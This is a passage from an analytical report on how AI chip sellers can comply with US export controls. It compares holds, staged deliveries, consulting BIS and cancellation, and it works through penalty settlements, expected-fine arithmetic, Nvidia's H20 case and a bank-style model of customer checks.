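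A pallet that had reached the airport but was not yet on the aircraft is a borderline case, and the seller should have a lawyer check the clause before relying on it. WilmerHale describes the clause as letting the shipments it covers proceed under the prior rules. Those rules included the "for an entity" control and General Prohibition 10, so the clause doesn't help a seller that knows its chips are going on to China.

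Under the 90-day clause, data centers that were already providing "significant" computing power to restricted companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a license. A tenant that signed up on 25 November gets no grace period, and nothing in the clause suggests that an operator may expand an existing tenant's capacity in the meantime.

A more basic problem, according to WilmerHale, is that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition these licenses would lift. The operator isn't exporting anything when it keeps renting out chips it already has. The firm adds that the rule doesn't define "significant" for this purpose, although BIS seems to mean the 12,000,000 TPP threshold.

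This uncertainty affects sellers that maintain the hardware. Suppose a Chinese company has rented 70 percent of a Malaysian data center since 2024, and a cooling fault damages some of the servers in January 2027. If the rental was lawful until November, the operator is within its 90 days and the seller can presumably make the repair. But if BIS is right that the 2023 control always covered such rentals, the original export may have been a violation, and General Prohibition 10 would forbid the repair regardless of the 90 days. The rule doesn't clearly say that the transition period cures past violations, and BIS has asked companies to disclose them. The seller should ask for permission before sending an engineer. Waiting may well be too cautious, but the operator can run on fewer servers for a few weeks.

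The seller must consider later changes even if a new sale involves no restricted tenants. If it ships without a license, it must send the recipient a written notice about changes of use. The notice must also tell the recipient to follow BIS's customer-checking guidance, according to The National Law Review. Putting the notice in the contract as well gives the seller a remedy if the operator ignores it.

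### Cancelling as a last resort

Guidance on responsible business generally discourages companies from ending a business relationship too soon, because a company that leaves loses its influence and because leaving can itself hurt people, such as workers who lose their jobs. Under the 2018 due diligence guidance from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a company can respond to harm connected with a business partner by continuing the relationship while it tries to reduce the risk, or by suspending it temporarily during that work. It can also end the relationship if those attempts fail, if the risk can't feasibly be reduced, or if the harm is severe.

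The first of the OECD's options, continuing to trade during mitigation, suits a clothing brand whose supplier has unsafe factories better than it suits a chip seller. The brand can keep buying shirts while the supplier installs fire exits. If a chip seller keeps delivering while an operator improves its customer checks, each delivery may be a separate violation, and the chips can't be recalled once they are in China. So the seller can't use this option while a red flag is unexplained or a license is missing. It can still apply the reasoning behind the option by suspending deliveries and continuing to talk, provided the talks are about resolving the doubt. Negotiating the repair or resale of chips it knows were diverted is itself prohibited.

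Cancelling an order makes sense once keeping it suspended would achieve nothing more. This can happen when the buyer has lied about a material fact, BIS has denied the license and rejected every alternative, or the deadline has passed without an answer. Cancelling is premature if the buyer only needs another month to get its landlord's signature.

Cancelling would also reduce the seller's leverage to inspect the chips it has already delivered. An operator with 2,000 delivered chips and 6,000 on order has a strong reason to admit inspectors. It has much less reason after cancellation, even if the contract grants audit rights. If the seller believes the first 2,000 chips are still in place, it may do better to keep the remaining order suspended for a while and use it to get a full inspection. If the inspection finds servers missing, this reason to delay cancellation no longer applies.

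### When a refused buyer goes to another seller

Refusing a sale may not stop a determined buyer, who can order from someone else. National Law Review describes how demand for AI chips moved from China to neighboring countries when the rules blocked direct sales. That lends the concern some support, but we can't infer from it how often an individual buyer finds a second seller after a refusal.

Refusing an order can still limit a buyer's supply, even if other sellers might fill it. If a refused buyer has a 70 percent chance of getting the same 800 chips elsewhere, refusing keeps 240 chips from it on average and delays the rest. That chance depends on who refuses. A buyer can easily replace one distributor among dozens, but if Nvidia declines to allocate chips for the order, every server maker needs another source for them. A distributor that refuses a suspicious buyer should therefore tell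 the manufacturer, if its contracts allow it. If a seller does ship, the fact that a less careful competitor exists is not a legal defense.

A warning also gives the second seller a red flag about a buyer that had looked ordinary. BIS's guidance already treats some substitute buyers as suspicious, namely new customers whose senior managers overlap with those of a company on the Entity List, or that order something the seller designed for a customer that is now listed. Neither test identifies a buyer that another seller has refused if no government has listed it.

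A seller can most simply warn other suppliers by telling BIS, which can write to them. According to Part 764, failing to report potential violations can lead BIS to issue licenses it shouldn't. The reporting duty proposed in the Chip Security Act wouldn't cover most refusals, because a seller that cancels because a question went unanswered hasn't learned of any diversion.

Sellers could also warn each other directly. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets US financial institutions share information about suspected money laundering and protects them from liability when they follow its conditions. Chip sellers have no obvious equivalent. Competitors that agree not to supply a named company risk breaking antitrust law, and a seller that makes a false accusation could be sued for defamation. A shared register would be safer if it held checkable facts, such as the serial numbers of missing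 servers or an installation address that turned out to be a freight forwarder's, and each seller made its own decision.

The buyer would need a way to see and correct its entry. Otherwise, every seller could refuse a startup just because it replied slowly to one compliance department, and the startup might never learn why.

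## What each measure costs and what it prevents

A seller can usually work out what it gives up by delaying or refusing an order, but estimating what the refusal prevents is much harder, partly because the buyer may get the same chips elsewhere. The table compares the seller's five options.

| Measure | Lost or delayed revenue | Burden on honest buyers | Chips exposed to diversion | Legal exposure | Can the seller reverse it? |
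|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Delayed, or lost if the buyer gives up | Waiting, which hurts startups most | None during the hold | Low under export law, but a claim for late delivery is possible | Yes, at any time |
| Staged delivery | Later tranches arrive late | Repeated inspections and slower growth | At least the first tranche, and the whole order if the buyer is patient | Low for a cleared sale if the seller acts on each check | Only for tranches it hasn't shipped |
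| Consulting BIS | Delayed, probably four to seven months for a license | A long wait and disclosure of tenants | None until the seller ships, then the quantity it ships | Low if the seller discloses everything | Yes, but BIS keeps what it has learned |
| Changed order | Often a smaller or less profitable sale | New tenants, sites or terms | Depends on whether the change removes the doubt | Low if the change is real, high if it is a disguise | Yes, until delivery |
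| Cancellation | The whole margin, unless someone else takes the chips | Loss of the chips and of a place in the queue | None from this seller | None for the undelivered chips under export law, but a contract claim is possible | Rarely, once the chips go to someone else |

Of these measures, only staged delivery gives the buyer chips while the seller is still checking. In the earlier example, it cut expected diversion by about 59 percent, but did not reduce it when the buyer waited for the last tranche before diverting any chips.

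The legal exposure column combines two risks of very different sizes. A buyer's claim for late delivery might cost the seller a few percent of the price, while an export violation can cost more than the whole order is worth.

### Penalties and settlements

The maximum civil penalty is $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to BIS's *Penalties* page. Criminal penalties reach 20 years in prison and $1 million per violation.

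BIS normally raises the civil penalty amount every year for inflation, but the 2025 amount still applies. OMB's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, a memo from the White House budget office, explains that a government shutdown left no October 2025 price data for calculating the increase. Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* includes export control penalties among those affected.

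The fixed amount hardly matters for AI chips because twice the transaction value exceeds it for any sale above about $187,000, and one server in the Malaysian order costs $300,000.

BIS often settles for much less than the maximum:

| Company | Value of the goods | Civil penalty | Penalty as a multiple of the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | About $126 million | $252 million | 2 |
| Bosch | $72 million | $36 million | 0.5 |
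| Exyte | About $2.85 million | $1.5 million | 0.5 |

According to Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026), Applied Materials sent equipment to South Korea for further assembly and testing before it went to SMIC. BIS rejected a legal argument based on "substantial transformation", a customs concept under which enough further work gives goods a new origin. An advisory opinion might have tested that argument before the first shipment. Asking for one would have delayed some sales, but would almost certainly have cost less than the $252 million the case cost the company.

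Exyte, a German engineering company, paid a penalty for its Shanghai subsidiary's role in transferring more than 800 items, ordinary components such as flowmeters, to a listed SMIC company within China. Exyte had disclosed the violations itself, which helped reduce the penalty from a possible maximum of more than $5 million, according to Mondaq.

*Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in 'illicit' sales* (Morales, 2026) reports that Bosch made the sales to Huawei between 2020 and 2024. The penalty was a quarter of the $144 million that a limit of twice the sales' value would have allowed.

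A company may also have to pay more than the civil penalty. Cadence Design Systems paid $45 million in forfeitures on top of its $95 million administrative penalty, according to Morrison Foerster.

### Why a fine may not deter a seller

In a hypothetical example, a chip company has a $400 million order with a gross margin of 70 percent. If it ships the order, it earns $280 million after the cost of making the chips. There is a 10 percent chance that the buyer will divert them.

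The maximum fine is twice the order's value, or $800 million. Ten percent of that is $80 million, so the company compares $280 million of margin with an expected fine of at most $80 million.

The real figure is probably lower. BIS may never discover the diversion, may be unable to prove that the seller broke a rule, or may settle for less than the maximum. The expected fine is:

V × p × c × k

V is the value of the order, p is the chance that the chips are diverted, c is the chance that BIS discovers a diversion and establishes that the seller committed a violation, and k is the fine as a multiple of V.

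| Size of the fine | BIS succeeds every time | BIS succeeds one time in four |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the value (current maximum) | $80 million | $20 million |
| Half the value (as for Bosch) | $20 million | $5 million |
| Four times the value (proposed maximum) | $160 million | $40 million |

Each of these amounts is far below $280 million. Even if BIS always succeeded and always imposed the current maximum, the chance of diversion would have to reach 35 percent before the expected fine equaled the margin. If BIS succeeded only one time in four, a seller that was certain its buyer was a smuggler would face an expected fine of $200 million and still expect to gain $80 million.

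The last row of the table comes from a bill in Congress that would raise the civil maximum to $1.2 million per violation or four times the transaction value (Office of Congressman Keith Self, *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement of U.S. Export Control*, 2025). Senators from both parties have introduced a matching bill (Office of Senator John Kennedy, *Kennedy, Kim introduce bipartisan bill to strengthen penalties for illegal exports*). In September 2026 CSIS still described legislation to raise the fines as pending. Doubling the maximum would help, but in this example raising the chance of detection from 25% to 100% would have twice the effect.

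The result also depends on who is selling. A chip designer might earn a 70 percent margin, but a distributor could earn 10 percent, or $40 million, on the same order. An expected fine of $80 million would be twice that. Fines based on the value of a sale therefore weigh most heavily on the companies that earn least from the sale, even though the designer may be able to stop supply to every distributor at once.

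The seller can't use this calculation in place of its checks. It isn't allowed to ship an order with an unexplained red flag, however large the margin. The example shows how little a seller might lose financially by breaking that rule if fines were the only consequence.

### When another buyer is waiting

For the newest chips, refusing the order may not cost the company its margin, as the example has so far assumed it would. In April 2025 the Institute for Progress, a think tank that favors tighter controls, argued that manufacturing capacity, not demand, limited Nvidia's sales, and that several firms were willing to buy each chip. Oracle's Larry Ellison described a 2024 dinner with Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang as "begging for GPUs".

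Suppose the company can find another buyer at the same price within 30 days, and its cost of capital is 8 percent a year. A 30-day delay in receiving $400 million costs about $2.6 million. That is less than the smallest expected fine in the table, so refusing the risky buyer is now the better choice even on financial grounds alone.

A hold is a middle option between shipping and refusing. The order is for 16,000 chips at $25,000 each. We assume that a 30-day hold lets the seller catch 60 percent of diverters but also wrongly turns away 5 percent of honest buyers. We also assume that the replacement buyer is honest, and we leave fines out of the costs below.

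| Plan | Cost with no other buyer | Cost with another buyer at the same price | Expected chips diverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship at once | None | None | 1,600 |
| Hold for 30 days, then ship or refuse | $32 million | $3 million | 640 |
| Cancel | $280 million | $2.6 million | 0 |

Most of the $32 million is lost margin on refused orders. Out of every 100 such buyers, the seller would turn away six diverters and four to five honest companies.

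If the seller has no other buyer, whether the hold is worth its cost depends on the size of the fine. The hold cuts the highest expected fine under current law from $80 million to $32 million, which saves $48 million, more than the hold costs. If BIS fines the seller only half the order's value, the hold saves $12 million, less than it costs. If another buyer is waiting, the hold is worth its cost in both cases.

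When chips are scarce, the company can resell them, so cancelling an order costs it no more than holding it. The company then has no financial reason to spend a month learning about an unfamiliar buyer, although nine out of ten such buyers are honest. What honest buyers lose from cancelled orders doesn't appear in the seller's accounts.

Not every seller will meet these conditions. A distributor may not know anyone else who wants a hundred H100 servers in a particular configuration, and older chips lose value while they sit unsold. If the second buyer pays less, the company has to recover at least 71 percent of its original margin for cancelling to cost less than an expected fine of $80 million, and at least 93 percent if the expected fine is $20 million.

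Demand could also weaken. Mint's *Nvidia is the central bank of AI* reports that large technology companies account for about half of Nvidia's revenue and that most have begun designing their own chips, which cost a fifth to a third as much as Nvidia's. If these companies buy less, refusing a doubtful customer will become more expensive, and sales staff will face more pressure to replace the lost business.

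### Costs outside the calculation

Employees who knowingly arrange an illegal sale can go to prison, so they have more at stake in the decision than the company's margin. BIS investigations led to criminal convictions of 65 people and companies in fiscal year 2025, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. Morrison Foerster lists probation, annual compliance reports and internal audits as possible penalties for a convicted company, in addition to fines. An investigation is disruptive even if it ends without charges, because the government can demand documents, interview staff and copy the contents of their computers.

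Losing export privileges could cost far more than a fine. BIS can issue a temporary denial order for up to 180 days without first hearing from the company, and can generally renew it. While a company is under a denial order, other businesses may not take part in its export transactions that are subject to the EAR. After certain criminal convictions, the Commerce Secretary can deny export privileges for up to ten years.

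A seller that exports $10 billion of chips a year at a 70 percent margin would lose about $3.5 billion from a 180-day denial order, so even a 1 percent chance of one is an expected loss of $35 million. BIS issued 29 denial orders in fiscal year 2025. It would probably hesitate to impose one on a chip designer that much of the world's AI industry depends on, because the order would also cut off its honest customers. A small distributor doesn't have that protection, and six months without exports might put it out of business.

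Reputational damage from poor export checks is hard to separate from the effects of a company's other troubles. Nvidia announced on 12 November 2026 that Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive. Mint's *Nvidia needs to think like a bank*, an opinion column by a venture capitalist, notes that the resignation followed both reports about his personal conduct and the inquiries into Megaspeed. The resulting disruption therefore should not be attributed entirely to poor export checks.

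The seller's calculation doesn't include harm to national security. Sixteen thousand H100s have about 21 times the computing power that triggers the license requirement in § 744.24. If a military laboratory received them, the harm would fall on people other than the seller, and nobody has a convincing way to price it. This is the best argument for making the seller's penalty larger than its profit. If a fine only took away the profit, a seller that expected to escape detection some of the time would still have a reason to ship.

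### When the government stops a sale

The clearest large example of a blocked sale is Nvidia's H20, a less powerful chip that the company could sell in China without a license until April 2025. The Institute for Progress put the pending orders from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent at more than 1.3 million chips, worth over $16 billion. Soon after the institute published that estimate, Nvidia disclosed that the US government had told it the exports broke restrictions on chips for supercomputers.

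The $16 billion was the value of the orders, not Nvidia's loss. Nvidia would still have had to spend money to make the chips it had not yet built, and it could use some of the manufacturing capacity for those chips to supply other customers. Finished H20s were a bigger problem because Nvidia had designed them to fit the limits on sales to China, and buyers elsewhere could order more powerful models.

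That cost came from a government decision, so it doesn't measure what a seller's own hold would cost. A seller can hold one buyer's order before making the chips and release it the next day. Nvidia faced a restriction on an entire product in its main market, and only the government could lift it.

The case suggests that ignoring a doubt can make a later stop more expensive. The Institute for Progress had argued that the size of the orders was a red flag. To stay below the supercomputer thresholds, the three buyers would have needed around 500 separate data centers, each with fewer than about 2,700 H20s, whereas companies building AI data centers usually want to concentrate their chips. If Nvidia had asked where the chips would go before it committed to production, it might have had less unsold stock when the government stepped in. But the institute was campaigning for the stop, and it conceded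 that the buyers could in theory have complied.

### Disagreements about the burden

Chip companies tend to emphasize sales they can't get back, such as the business that exporters in the CSIS survey lost to licensing delays. The venture capitalist in Mint adds that developers who write software for Nvidia's chips have a reason to keep buying them, and that cutting off Chinese developers may, in the longer term, give Chinese chipmakers a captive market in which to improve. A cloud company that Nvidia refuses may also turn to a Chinese supplier.

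This argument is more persuasive about a ban on a whole market than about a hold on one order. A three-week hold is unlikely to make a data center operator rewrite its software, though a seller that routinely takes six months to decide might well do so.

Some commentators who want strict controls on China also object to restricting rentals. In the podcast *Jensen Out, MATCH Act In?*, Schneider, Patel and Nanos discuss renting to Chinese companies as a way for foreign operators to earn the profit and keep a "kill switch", since an operator can disconnect a tenant. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis would rather restrict the equipment used to make chips. The kill switch is an advantage over selling the hardware, but it only works if the operator knows who the tenant is and is willing to give up the rent. It also can't undo any model training the tenant has already finished.

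Security analysts worry more about sellers that have too little reason to look for smuggling. The Institute for Progress says that US chip firms "indirectly profit from chip smuggling" and so have had little incentive to add location checks. This doesn't mean they help smugglers. A designer earns the same from a chip whether or not the distributor's customer is honest, and it would have to pay for checks to find out. The institute favors the kind of incentive Burga proposed, which would let a seller gain sales by improving security.

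David Peters, who runs enforcement at BIS, made a similar complaint to Congress in February 2026, saying that current fines "are not enough to punish and deter bad actors", according to The Hans India's *US vows tougher export control enforcement*. He compared them with the fines for military exports, which can reach about $1.2 million per violation. In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler said that too many companies had treated export controls as "a cost of doing business", according to Mondaq. The $400 million example supports both officials on fines, but it leaves out the threat of prison, which they can also use.

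Compliance lawyers say their work is growing. Thea Kendler, who led export administration at BIS before joining the law firm Mayer Brown, described a "significant increase" in what the government expects of companies after the May 2025 guidance (Export Compliance Daily, *Former BIS Official*). Strict liability leaves even careful sellers with some risk, which gives them a reason to avoid complicated customers.

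Customer screening continues after the sale. According to Legal 500, some of Lambda Research's alleged violations arose because it kept making software updates available to an existing customer after BIS added the customer to the Entity List. A large chip company can assign someone to check its customers against every new list, but at a firm with a few dozen employees, the job may go to an accountant who also handles shipping.

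These complaints need different remedies. Faster decisions and clearer definitions would reduce delay without weakening any control. Higher fines would strengthen incentives to comply, but they would also make honest sellers more cautious unless BIS explained more clearly what counts as an adequate check. Powers describes a shift from outreach to enforcement, which makes the consequences of a mistake more serious and mistakes harder to avoid.

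### Should chip sellers act like banks?

Three days after Huang's resignation, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if Nvidia were a bank, a regulator would already be on site and executives would be gone, Mint reported. He also asked what Nvidia knew about its customers.

Part of the comparison with banks works well. Banks have to find out who is really behind an account, and chip sellers have to find out who is behind an order. Both can employ someone with the authority to refuse profitable business. Chip sellers could adopt these practices without a new law, and a seller with a proper hold procedure already has most of them.

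The comparison with banks is weaker after the sale. A bank sees its customer's transactions for as long as the account is open, and it can freeze money that is still there. A chip seller ships a server and may never see it again. A data center operator is much more like a bank, because it has continuing accounts, meters their usage and can cut them off. Bank-style monitoring would therefore make more sense for operators than for chip sellers.

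Supervision also differs. BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, covering every kind of product it controls. It would need many more people to station examiners inside large chip companies. The administration has asked Congress to raise BIS's enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million, but that money would also need to cover investigations of many other goods.

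Like a bank, Nvidia also provides financing. Over the past three years it has pledged to invest more than $70 billion in startups and offered customers $300 billion in financial support, according to Mint. If it refuses a buyer it has funded, it could lose the sale and some of the value of its investment. That is a strong reason to keep the people who manage those investments out of decisions about holds. But financing a buyer also gives a seller more leverage, because it can make quarterly access to tenant records a condition of the money.

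The main danger in copying banks' customer checks is that chip sellers might drop whole regions. A bank can close an account when checking the customer costs more than the customer brings in, and it can leave a country where many customers are like that. Suppose a chip distributor earns $200,000 a year from a small data center in Indonesia and proper checks cost $150,000. A modest risk of a fine could wipe out the remaining $50,000. If its other Indonesian customers are similar, the distributor can avoid the expense and risk by refusing them all.

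The November 2026 rule increases this temptation. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that BIS describes the five newly controlled countries as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The rule exempts US-owned recipients, so a seller could respond by supplying only US-owned data centers there. That would be lawful and easy to administer, but a Malaysian university or startup would then depend on foreign cloud companies.

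According to Mint, Nvidia announced in November 2026 that it would stop selling the H200 in China. That trade was unusual, with its own licensing terms and a 25 percent tariff, so Nvidia's exit is weak evidence of whether sellers will abandon Southeast Asia.

Refusing all orders from a region would also miss many smugglers. In three of the criminal cases described earlier, the alleged smugglers used companies or warehouses in the US, so a seller that turned away every order from Malaysia could still have supplied them. A seller that asked each buyer who would run the chips and where would have a better chance of catching smugglers, and could still sell to honest Malaysian companies.

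To avoid treating small foreign buyers unfairly, a seller could require a written, buyer-specific reason for each refusal and have a second person review refusals of buyers from countries with few approved customers. BIS could help by describing checks that a small data center can afford. Chip scarcity makes both harder, because a seller that can sell all its chips to other customers gains little from treating small foreign buyers fairly.

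### What has been measured

BIS recorded 705 detentions of shipments and 232 seizures in fiscal year 2025. Peters reported that his enforcement staff, funded at $87 million that year, produced $192 million in criminal and administrative penalties.

These figures don't show how much diversion the agency prevented. A rise in seizures could mean that officials are catching more smugglers, that there are more smugglers, or both. The penalties partly reflect violations that a few large companies committed years earlier. The figures also cover many products besides AI chips.

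Surveys have asked exporters about license delays and lost business, but they contain much less information about buyers. Nobody publishes how many AI chip orders sellers hold each year, how long the holds last, or how many of the buyers turn out to be honest. A hold that stops a smuggler may not appear in any statistics, because the buyer just stops replying.

None of the published figures compares holds, staged deliveries, consultation, changed orders and cancellations, so the comparisons here rest on the law, individual cases and invented numbers such as the 60 percent detection rate.

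Sellers could replace some of those numbers fairly cheaply. A large seller could record why it held each order, what evidence ended the hold and what later inspections found. It could also have experienced staff pose as buyers with forged documents and count how often its reviewers caught them. If several companies pooled their results, with customers' names removed, they would have a first estimate of how often a hold catches a diverter and how often it stops an honest buyer. Even then, they would learn only about diversion that somebody eventually discovered.
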